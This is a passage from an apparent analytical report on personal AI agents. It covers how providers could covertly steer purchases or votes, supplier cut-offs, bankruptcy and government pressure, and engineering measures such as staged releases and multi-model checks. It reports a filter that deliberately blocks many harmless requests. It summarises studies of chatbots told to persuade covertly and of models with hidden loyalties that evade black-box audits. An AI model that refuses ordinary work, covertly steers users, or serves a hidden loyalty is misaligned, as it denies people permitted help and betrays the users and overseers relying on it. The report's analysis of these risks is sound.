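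In a simulation from *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), shopping agents competed for ten headphone products, with only one unit of each available. Assigning the products through a bargaining procedure instead of at random cut the share of agents that did worse than their fallback from 50.3% to 15.6%.

The procedure requires information about what each user wants, and users have a reason to exaggerate. A patient who learns that the 9 a.m. places go to people who can't come later will be tempted to tell the agent that no other time will do. The report on the simulation warns against assuming that agents are truthful and recommends either an incentive to be honest or a clear disclosure to users.

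Even with honest users, someone has to get the worse slot. A patient who slightly prefers 9 a.m. may get 4 p.m. because their agent left the earlier slot for a stranger. Most people would probably accept this if they knew about it and expected to benefit another day. But an agent that did this without telling its user would no longer be acting only for that user.

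## How a provider can use its position over users

In the clinic example, an agent that gives up a 9 a.m. appointment so a stranger can have it is following its provider's policy as well as its user's request. That policy helps patients as a group. The provider could just as easily introduce a policy that helps only itself, and users would be no more likely to notice.

### Three parties instead of two

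Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A person who delegates a task usually knows less about it than whoever carries it out, and the two may want different things. Someone who sells a house through an estate agent on a 2% commission would like to hold out for another £10,000, but the estate agent would earn only £200 of it and may prefer a quick sale. Sellers protect themselves by tying pay to results, checking the work, and hiring someone else next time.

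A personal agent involves a third party, the provider. The user gives the agent a task, but the provider's training, standing instructions and filters determine how the agent interprets it. The provider's interests can conflict with the user's even if the software has none of its own.

Customers' usual protections against a seller are weaker with personal agents. A subscription costs the same whether the agent finds a cheap flight or an expensive one. The user sees the flight the agent chose but not the ones it passed over. Switching agents can take a lot of work.

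The provider and the user often want the same thing, since a company that charges $20 a month needs its customers to renew. Their interests diverge most where users can't judge quality. For example, a provider saves money on computing if its agents compare five flights instead of fifty. Taking a fee from an airline would give the provider a stronger conflict of interest.

A provider should sometimes override users, for example by stopping an agent from harassing its user's neighbour even if the user wants it to. The worrying policies are those that users would object to if they knew about them and that protect nobody else.

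### What the provider controls

Training affects every choice an agent makes and leaves little for outsiders to inspect. In April 2025, a training change made GPT-4o flatter its users and reached hundreds of millions of people, though OpenAI didn't intend the flattery. No public case shows a provider training a personal agent to favour its business partners. Such a bias would be hard to recognise, because models have unexplained preferences anyway. In the mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues, Claude bought one Fitbit watch far more often than the other models did, and there is no sign that anyone had paid for this.

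Standing instructions are much quicker to change. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced part of Claude's standing instructions, on a US government order that had taken two Claude models out of service. Claude was to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and give a fair account without personal opinions. These instructions are even-handed and Anthropic publishes them, but the company is still deciding how its model will discuss a dispute in which the company has a stake.

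In the best-known case of biased ranking, the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above rivals' in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Google's users could still find the rivals by scrolling down, but the user of a personal agent may never see the list of options.

Fees from sellers give a provider a reason to bias how its agents rank products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although the industry had earlier called advertising in chats a "last resort". These experiments don't show that payments have changed what any personal agent buys. A commission on completed sales would tempt a provider more than advertising, since the provider would earn it only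 if the agent bought the product.

A provider with many users can also see their plans. If 200,000 agents start looking for hotels in one city for the same weekend, the provider learns about the surge before the hotels do and could sell the forecast. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires 30-day retention of customers' data with its Fable 5 model to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the data commercially, but a company with such records could.

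A provider can limit what users do through the requests its model refuses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity filter to block many requests that were probably harmless. A stricter version, added in June 2026, flagged harmless coding requests even more often. When the filter blocks a request, users get a notice and an older model answers instead. Without such a notice, users could mistake a self-interested refusal for caution. For example, if an agent cited security when declining to move savings to a bank that competed with the provider's partner, the user would have trouble proving that security wasn't the reason.

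Price is the most visible of these tools. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, most subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and then had to buy usage credits to keep using it. That change applied to whole plans, but a provider could also charge each user a different price. The agents' memories would help it work out which users would find it hardest to leave.

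Providers can also withdraw access altogether, which they have done to several companies.

### A diversion that no user can see

Aggregated leverage is the influence a provider has over outcomes through all the agents it hosts taken together. Suppose a provider hosts 50 million agents, each makes 20 purchases a year at $40 each, and the provider diverts 1% of the purchases to sellers it favours. The amount of money that moves is

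50,000,000 × 20 × 1% × $40 = $400 million a year

The average user would have one purchase diverted every five years. Each diverted purchase would be a reasonable product from a real shop, so no user would see an odd pattern.

At a 10% commission, the provider would earn $40 million from the $400 million in diverted purchases. If each diverted product was worth $4 less to its buyer than the best alternative, users would lose $40 million in total, or 80 cents each. Sellers could be affected much more. If all the diverted purchases were in one product market worth $2 billion a year, a fifth of that market's sales would go to different sellers.

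Finding the diversion requires many users' records. Suppose a favoured seller normally gets 10% of purchases and the diversion raises its share to 11%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard statistical test, an investigator needs about 15,000 purchases from before the change and 15,000 from after. One user would need more than 700 years of records on each side. A consumer group could do it with 750 volunteers and a year of records on each side, and the provider could do it almost immediately with its own logs. None of them could tell from these records alone whether the seller had paid for the extra sales or improved its product.

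A provider with paying customers may have too much to lose from a scandal. If all 50 million users pay $20 a month, subscriptions bring in $12 billion a year. Losing 5% of those users for a year would cost $600 million, so a $40 million commission would be worth the risk only if the chance of discovery was below about 7% a year. This deterrent is weaker when users pay nothing. Meta, for instance, earns most of its money from advertising and offers a free version of Muse.

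Splitting the agents among four providers doesn't reduce the total diverted if all four divert 1% of purchases. Splitting them helps if one provider can prove that it doesn't divert purchases and users can then switch to it.

### Experiments on steering

Salvi and colleagues tested how well AI can steer shoppers and how often shoppers notice. In two experiments, 2,012 people who often read e-books each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

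| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

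Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores. Most participants noticed no bias. When the chatbot tried to persuade them openly, only 22.3% reported any, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

The labels made little difference to what people chose, and the small drop could have been chance. This is a problem for disclosure rules, which depend on people discounting what they know is a promotion. The five AI models tested, each from a different developer, had similar effects, so having more providers would not protect users if all of them instructed their models to persuade.

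The stakes were low, however. Participants could swap their book for a $1 bonus, and more than 60% in every group did. They may not have cared much which book they picked, and might be harder to steer when choosing a mortgage. On the other hand, the participants made the final choice themselves. If a personal agent completes purchases without asking, a provider could steer those purchases without having to persuade the user.

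Users may have a simple defence against some steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that an extra user instruction of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the preference for sponsored products in all 12 models tested, except when those products were harmful. But the user has to know about the instruction, and a provider could train later models to respond to it differently.

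Steering can also happen before the agent ranks anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) used simulated shoppers to examine the effects of a platform choosing which questions to ask. Suppose a hotel that pays the provider has a fine pool but thin walls. The agent asks whether the user would like a pool, but not whether they want a quiet room, which matters more to them. The user truthfully says yes to the pool, and the agent recommends the hotel. The ranking software can follow the stated preferences faithfully without any information about the payment, so an audit of the ranking alone would find nothing wrong.

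Auditors also need to test the consumer products people use, because their system prompts can differ from those used with developer APIs. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations from major providers, notes that most earlier work relied on questions written by researchers and on developer APIs rather than consumer products.

A preference built in by training is even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, experimented with models that secretly served someone's interests. Testers who didn't know whom a model served failed to discover the loyalty by questioning it, but a check of the training data revealed it. A regulator that can only test the finished agent is therefore badly placed to rule out a hidden loyalty, and access to the provider's training records would help more.

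### Three companies that lost access

Providers have cut off other companies at least three times since 2025. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding tool. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says that Windsurf's free users lost direct access to those models and could continue only with a key that charged usage to their own Anthropic account. Paid users had direct access to a newer Claude model by 16 July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and he also mentioned limited computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition bought Windsurf instead.

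Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reported that OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5 before its release. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, and OpenAI replied that such tests were "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to American Bazaar.

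A year later, on 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, another coding tool, and would not supply it with future models, including Astra. SpaceX had bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

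| Customer | Notice | Share of the customer's traffic affected |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Less than a week | No figure given |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Effectively none | No figure given |
| Cursor, announced August 2026 | 76 days, to 12 November | About 5% |

The 5% figure comes from Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell. Beam AI's *3 Model Cutoffs in 14 Months* (2026) reports the figure and argues that the damage from a cut-off depends on how much of a company's work runs on the supplier that leaves. Beam AI sells software for running agents, so it has an interest in the argument, but the Cursor case supports it. Cursor already offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's own AI company.

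An individual with one personal agent depends on its provider for all of the agent's work, and has no custom contract with a notice period and no engineers to connect another model. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that EU switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

All three disputes were between companies that make rival products, so they are weak evidence that providers will abandon ordinary customers, who don't compete with them. A personal user is more likely to lose access through a suspected breach of the rules, a change to the plan or a government order. The closest case so far is probably Anthropic's reported decision in April 2026 to stop OpenClaw users from running their agents on Claude subscriptions. Those users still had their software and files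 on their own machines and could connect another model. If the provider stores everything and closes a person's account, that person may lose their bookings, their contacts and the record of what the agent has promised other people, with no engineer working to restore them as there would be after an accidental outage.

### When the provider runs out of money

A provider can also be forced out of business. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A bankrupt company sells its assets to pay its creditors, and a company like this one has few assets more valuable than its users and their data. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reported in November that the states objected to the sale.

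In early December, a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said when it announced the sale that the service would keep running and that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. A company that adult users hadn't chosen would therefore hold what they had confided to a chatbot.

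A personal agent's records would be more sensitive, because they could include medical appointments, bank statements and the passwords to dozens of accounts. A user can cancel the agent's permissions at the bank or the email company, which stops a new owner from using them. But the user has to do this for each account, and it doesn't erase what the agent has already stored.

The number of users affects what a court can do when a provider fails. If a small provider closes, its rivals can probably take in all its users within weeks. No provider with 50 million agents has failed yet, but if one ran out of money, its creditors, the court and probably the government would all want to keep it running. Whoever paid for that would gain the same influence over users as the old owner had.

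### Why users might stay anyway

Users who dislike a provider's conduct can leave, but lock-in makes this difficult, partly because a new agent starts without the old one's notes about the user. These might record that the user's sister can't eat nuts, or that the plumber comes only if someone phones twice. Even if the old provider lets users download the notes, another model may interpret them differently.

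Credentials also make it harder to switch providers. Permission to read a mailbox normally belongs to one provider's connector, so a user who switches has to grant it again, and the same is true for the calendar, the bank and every shop. Someone who keeps passwords in an independent manager such as 1Password can bring them along. Users also learn which requests an agent handles badly and how much checking its work needs, and they would have to learn this again with another agent.

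Suppose that switching takes 12 hours of reconnecting accounts and correcting the new agent's mistakes, and that a user values an hour at $20. Switching then costs the user $240, or $10 a month if they expect to keep the new agent for two years. The current provider can therefore charge up to $10 a month more than an equally good rival without losing this user. Across 50 million similar users, that is as much as $6 billion a year, fifteen times the sales diverted in the earlier example. A provider that can raise its price this much may have little need to steer users secretly.

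These numbers are invented, and competition would return some of the money to users. Rivals can offer free months or software that moves a user's memory and settings. A provider that expects to profit from users later may also charge them less at first, which is good for people who leave early and bad for those who stay. Nobody has measured switching costs for personal agents. These costs should rise as memories grow, so even if people switch freely in the first year, switching could be much harder by the third.

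### Pressure from governments

A government can use a provider's position without owning the company. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, both released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that such a minor finding didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so an agent that could run on an older Claude model would have kept working.

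To get the export controls on Fable 5 lifted, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic says the information it will share concerns misuse patterns and ways around its safeguards, not ordinary customers. Still, if the provider's agents read people's mail and paid their bills, a duty to report would cover far more of their lives, and users would depend on how the company and the government defined "malicious".

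Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to authorise the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the resulting court case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In March 2026, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, described the June order as an escalation of the conflict, but Anthropic attributes the order to the Amazon report.

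Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the government in a related case. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

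On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic can support opposite conclusions about concentrated providers. The Pentagon's complaint is partly that of a customer whose supplier controls what its product will do. Private users have the same problem without the Pentagon's ability to retaliate. But Anthropic's control over its model also allowed it to refuse a use that many citizens would oppose.

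Concentration makes government pressure more effective, because one letter to a provider can change what most people's agents do the same day. More providers would help only if some were willing to resist or were outside the government's reach, since the government could send the same order to four American companies as easily as to one. Such an order would have much less effect on open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

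### From purchases to political power

The largest worry is that a company or government that controls most people's agents could use them to gain political power. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems secretly loyal to an institution's leaders are a key risk factor for coups, and Lamerton and Roger start from this argument. People who seize power have usually needed the help of many others, who can refuse orders that a secretly loyal AI system would follow.

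A provider could influence an election simply by having its agents remind one party's supporters to vote. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed tens of millions of users a reminder to vote. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, found that users who saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no message. If a provider's agents gave an equally effective reminder to 25 million supporters of one party and to nobody else, that party would gain about 97,500 votes. This could decide a close national election if enough of those voters lived in closely contested areas.

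Each reminder would be accurate and useful, so its recipient would have no reason to complain. An agent could also do more than Facebook did, for example by keeping election day free in the calendar and booking a taxi to the polling station. But people who already get dozens of reminders a day from their agents might ignore one more. Nobody has shown that a provider has used personal agents this way. The best-documented product had a few million weekly users in 2026, so its effect would have been small.

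The risk of losing users to a rival restrains a provider only if a rival exists, switching is manageable and, above all, users know what the provider has done. Damage to its reputation also depends on discovery. A provider that openly supported a candidate would probably lose many customers, but selective reminders could be as hard for one user to notice as a diverted purchase. Researchers could find them by comparing the agents of volunteers from different parties, if they ran the test before the election.

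Staff can also object. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in its case against the Pentagon. They acted in a personal capacity, which suggests some people at these companies will take a public position on how governments use AI. Staff dissent is a better safeguard against projects that need many people, such as training a new model, than against a change to one line of standing instructions. It also weakens as AI does more of a company's work, because fewer employees can notice or refuse.

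The law can forbid secret political steering, but prosecutors would need the same evidence that users and rivals lack. All these replies become stronger if outsiders can inspect the provider's instructions, training records and logs. They are weakest when a government is directing the provider, since that government also controls the prosecutors.

### Agents that work for their users

The same leverage could benefit users. The 50 million agents in the earlier example spend $40 billion a year. If they bargained together and got a 5% discount, users would save $40 each, or $2 billion in total, which is five times the value of the purchases the provider diverted. A single shopper can't get this discount because a shop loses almost nothing if one person buys elsewhere. A provider that can move 1% of all purchases can credibly threaten to send business elsewhere, but only because its agents will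 follow its ranking.

Users are less certain to receive the discount. A shop willing to give up 5% of its price might pay it to the provider as a commission, and the provider would have to choose between taking the commission and getting users the discount. Competition between providers would lead them to pass some of the saving on to users. Small sellers might suffer either way because they have less room to cut their prices than large ones.

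Several proposals aim to make providers put their users' interests first. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies holding people's personal data should owe them duties similar to those of a doctor or lawyer, including loyalty. A provider with such a duty couldn't accept a secret commission for steering a user's purchase. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests can conflict with users'. They also worried that the idea would leave these companies dominant. Their objection is strongest for companies that earn their money from advertising. A provider paid only by its users would have less of a conflict, though it would still gain from lock-in.

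Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want users to control their agents directly. They call for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out independent agents. These measures would limit the provider's power more than a duty of loyalty would, but they would require more from governments and users.

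People who run OpenClaw with an open-weight model at home are already partly independent of model providers. No company can withdraw their model, raise its price or read their plans. They still depend on whoever trained the model, because any preference in the weights is also in their copy. They also have to do their own security work, which a large provider would probably do better. Most people may find it more practical to use an agent from a company that takes no money from sellers, keeps memory in a form the user can take elsewhere and can run the agent on several providers' models. The company could then catch secret steering by one provider more easily, by sending the same request to two providers' models and looking for a consistent difference in what they recommend.

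## Technical ways to limit common failures

A second provider's model can help expose secret steering and keep an agent running during an outage. Few technical measures help with as many of the four channels of risk (outages, attacks, similar decisions and the provider's power), and some reduce one risk but increase another. Engineers have used several of these measures in other software for decades, so there is good evidence about how they fail, but very little of it comes from personal agents.

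### Releasing changes in stages

Suppose a provider hosts 50 million agents and sends out a faulty update that stops them working, and its engineers take an hour to notice and withdraw it. If every agent gets the update at once, users lose 50 million agent-hours. If only 1% of agents get it first, users lose 500,000, a hundredth as much. If damage grows with the square of the fraction of agents that fail, it falls to a ten-thousandth. Even if engineers took ten hours to notice and withdraw the update because fewer users complained, users would lose only a tenth as many agent-hours as with a full release.

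Cloudflare used to send configuration changes to its whole network within seconds and valued the speed. It reconsidered after an outage in November 2025 and another on 5 December, which affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). By spring 2026, it had built a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the machines that have received them and automatically reverses a change if they have trouble. Cloudflare says the work would have prevented both outages. This is an engineering judgement, not a measurement, but gradual release is well suited to catching a file that crashes the first machines to load it.

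Cloudflare's machines also now keep using the last good file when they can't read a new one. If there is no good file, they let traffic through unchecked or block it, whichever does less harm. Letting traffic through makes sense for a bot filter, but an agent's safety filter needs a stricter rule, because otherwise an attacker could leave agents unguarded by breaking the filter. While the filter is down, an agent could still show its user the calendar, but it should not send payments or messages.

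A provider can also divide its agents among cells, which are separate copies of the service for different groups of users. With 20 equal cells, a database failure in one cell would stop 2.5 million agents instead of 50 million, and an attacker who took over one cell's servers would not automatically control the rest. Cloudflare does this for some services and updates the copy for free customers first. It released changes this way more than 50 times in one week, so releasing updates in stages needn't be slow.

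Each cell needs its own spare capacity, which costs money. A failure in a shared login service can still take down all 20 cells, and a prompt injection that works in one cell will work in the others if they run the same model. Free users also bear most of the early faults. If they rarely use a feature that paying customers depend on, a fault in that feature may go unnoticed until it reaches those customers.

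### Faults that take time to appear

Staged release works only if the fault appears while few agents have it. Suppose the provider gives an update to 1% of its 50 million agents on the first day, 10% on the second, half on the third and all of them on the fourth. If symptoms take three days to appear, 25 million agents already have the fault. If the update makes agents fail to renew insurance policies and the first complaints arrive after a week, all 50 million have had it for four days. The provider could wait longer at each stage, but that would also delay urgent security fixes for most users.

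Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults that emerged slowly in its coding tool in spring 2026. The first was a change that reduced how much the model reasoned by default, which Anthropic reversed after about five weeks. The second change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. For 15 days, a bug made the tool delete it again at every later step, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. The third change, an instruction to write less, lasted four days and lowered the score on one test by 3%.

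The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic has since promised longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. Less subtle faults can also last for days. An upgrade to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 made some of its answers worse for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025).

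Providers usually have enough data to detect small increases in failures quickly. If 500,000 agents each do ten tasks a day, they complete about 200,000 an hour. A rise in the failure rate from 2% to 2.1% would add about 200 failures an hour, roughly three times the usual random variation. The provider could detect this within an hour if it knew which tasks had failed, but it often won't know until users complain.

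A small trial also can't reveal harm that occurs only when many agents make the same choice. Suppose a new version makes agents choose the 7 a.m. flight, which has 100 seats left. In a 1% trial, agents try to book that flight for ten of 1,000 stranded passengers, and all ten get seats. After the full release, agents try to book it for all 1,000, and 900 don't get seats. To detect this problem beforehand, the provider would have to compare the agents' choices, not just their success rates, or simulate the full release. Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with tests that gradually increase exposure to possible harm.

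### Programs written separately that fail together

Using several providers protects users only if the providers' models fail at different times or on different tasks. Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two of three will rarely be wrong together.

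Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

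The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. Eight versions failed together on two cases. Some parts of the problem were hard, and students who had never met made the same geometry mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

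Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming instead of a disciplined process. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than the programs in those of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. A group led by NASA had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, using programs written with a method close to the one the critics preferred. Knight and Leveson added that they had never concluded that N-version programming doesn't work, only that engineers can't assume independent failures when they calculate its reliability.

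Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions were still better than one good one, and more cost-effective in the long run. The original data support him on reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that majority voting among three of the 27 versions cut the average failure rate by a factor of 19. Given the versions' individual failure rates, the factor would have been more than 600 if they had failed independently.

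The benefit is also hard to predict. In NASA's data, it ranged from a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the test conditions. Voting tended to help more in Knight and Leveson's data when the worst programs were removed, but in NASA's data it tended to help less when the programs were more reliable. Better AI models could therefore make a second model either more or less useful as a check. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concluded that diversity should help, but that nobody can easily tell how much it has helped a particular system. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argued that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently when the system needs the extreme reliability required of aircraft.

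### The experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked for the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million random cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the tools, but not in those from OpenAI's Codex.

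Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting could not remove the mistake that many programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and that figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Asking for the program in a different way made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values allowed, where a backup would be most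 useful.

The tasks in both studies had exact answers, and most errands don't. The studies still suggest that mixing models helps partially, and that the benefit depends on which models are mixed. In Nogueira and colleagues' results, the overlap in failures beyond what chance would produce was about three times as large for the most similar pair of different models as for the least similar pair. A company that wants a second model as a check should therefore measure how often the two fail together instead of just choosing a different brand.

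Two models can also protect a user without voting on the answer. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed, and a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when this happened. A personal agent could similarly ask its user for confirmation whenever a second provider's model flagged an irreversible payment.

Suppose agents propose 10 million payments a day, and the first model and the checker are each wrong about 1% of them. If their errors are independent, about 1,000 wrong payments get through. If the checker shares 40% of the first model's mistakes, 40,000 get through. The checker then stops the other 60,000 wrong payments and 60,000 good ones, so users have to answer 120,000 questions a day. Asking users to confirm payments this often is probably acceptable for large transfers, but not for groceries.

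### When training can separate errors

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one set of training data can produce several accurate models that don't all fail the same person. Their theory covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer someone a loan. The answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from the randomness of training. Another training run on the same data might get this person right, so fresh runs help. Let q be the chance that a single run gets the person wrong, averaged over possible datasets. Let ρ here be the chance that two runs with the same random choices but different data disagree about the person. If q is below one half, the chance that k fresh runs on one dataset all fail is at most

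(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets. For example, if q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three runs all fail at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. Three copies of one trained model would all fail 5% of the time.

Other errors come from missing data, and fresh runs can't fix those. If one applicant in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group, a dataset of 10,000 people has about a 37% chance of containing no one from that group. Every model trained on that dataset may then reject qualified people from the group. With 50,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 more people.

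Training models on separate data makes their errors independent, but it requires more data or leaves less for each model. Cohen and colleagues note that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can still have a lower joint failure rate than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

A shared base model can undo this benefit. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of a blind spot that makes every system built on it fail a particular person. Three systems built on that base then have a 10% chance of all failing that person. If the three systems used independently trained bases, each with the same 10% risk, the chance would be 0.1%. A provider that adapts one base model into three personal agents therefore gets little protection from flaws in the base. Training separate bases would cost far more, and they might still share gaps if they were all trained on the same public web pages.

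### What a second provider buys

A second provider helps most with outages, if it has spare capacity and doesn't share the component that failed. It helps against attacks only to the extent that an attack on one model doesn't work on the other. It is least certain to help with agents making similar decisions, since Ross and colleagues found that traders on different companies' models behaved no less alike than those on one company's models. A second provider can also limit the first one's power by letting users switch and compare recommendations.

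All this costs money and reduces privacy. A standby account also gives a thief a second agent to fool, though users could reduce that risk by letting the backup agent read but not make payments until they need it.

### Working without the main provider

An open-weight model can serve as a fallback that no provider can withdraw. Large ones are capable enough to run a whole agent, and some OpenClaw users reportedly switched to one, Kimi K2, when Anthropic changed its subscription rules. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-v3.2, did best of the 12 models. About 80% of each one's programs that passed a few basic checks also passed every test. Both models date from 2025, so these results probably understate what open-weight models could do by the end of 2026.

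Size is the main obstacle to running these models on a phone. GPT-OSS has about 120 billion weights, which take up 60 gigabytes at half a byte each, so it needs a powerful home computer or a rented server. A model with 12 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes and can fit on some expensive phones, but models of that size are more likely to lose track of a long task. Scores on programming problems are also weak evidence of whether a small model could finish an errand involving an airline, a calendar and a payment.

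A sensible fallback would therefore do less than the main agent. The table suggests how to divide the work.

| Task during an outage | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|
| Show bookings, deadlines and phone numbers | A plain list on the phone, with no model |
| Search saved mail or draft a reply | A small model on the phone |
| Find and book a replacement flight | A large open-weight model on another server, with the user's approval |
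| Finish a purchase that may already have gone through | Stop until the agent or user has checked with the shop |
| Pay someone new or change medical arrangements | Stop and tell the user |

To stop safely, an agent has to leave a record of what it has done, what remains and when it is due.

A fallback can also create a weakness. If the small model is easier to fool, an attacker could cause an outage to force agents onto it, then send malicious messages. If every phone came with the same small model, one attack might work on all of them.

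### Limits on what agents can do

Limits on what an agent can do reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, though they don't make the model more reliable. They are most useful when the bank or payment service enforces them, because they then still work even if someone has taken over the agent or its provider.

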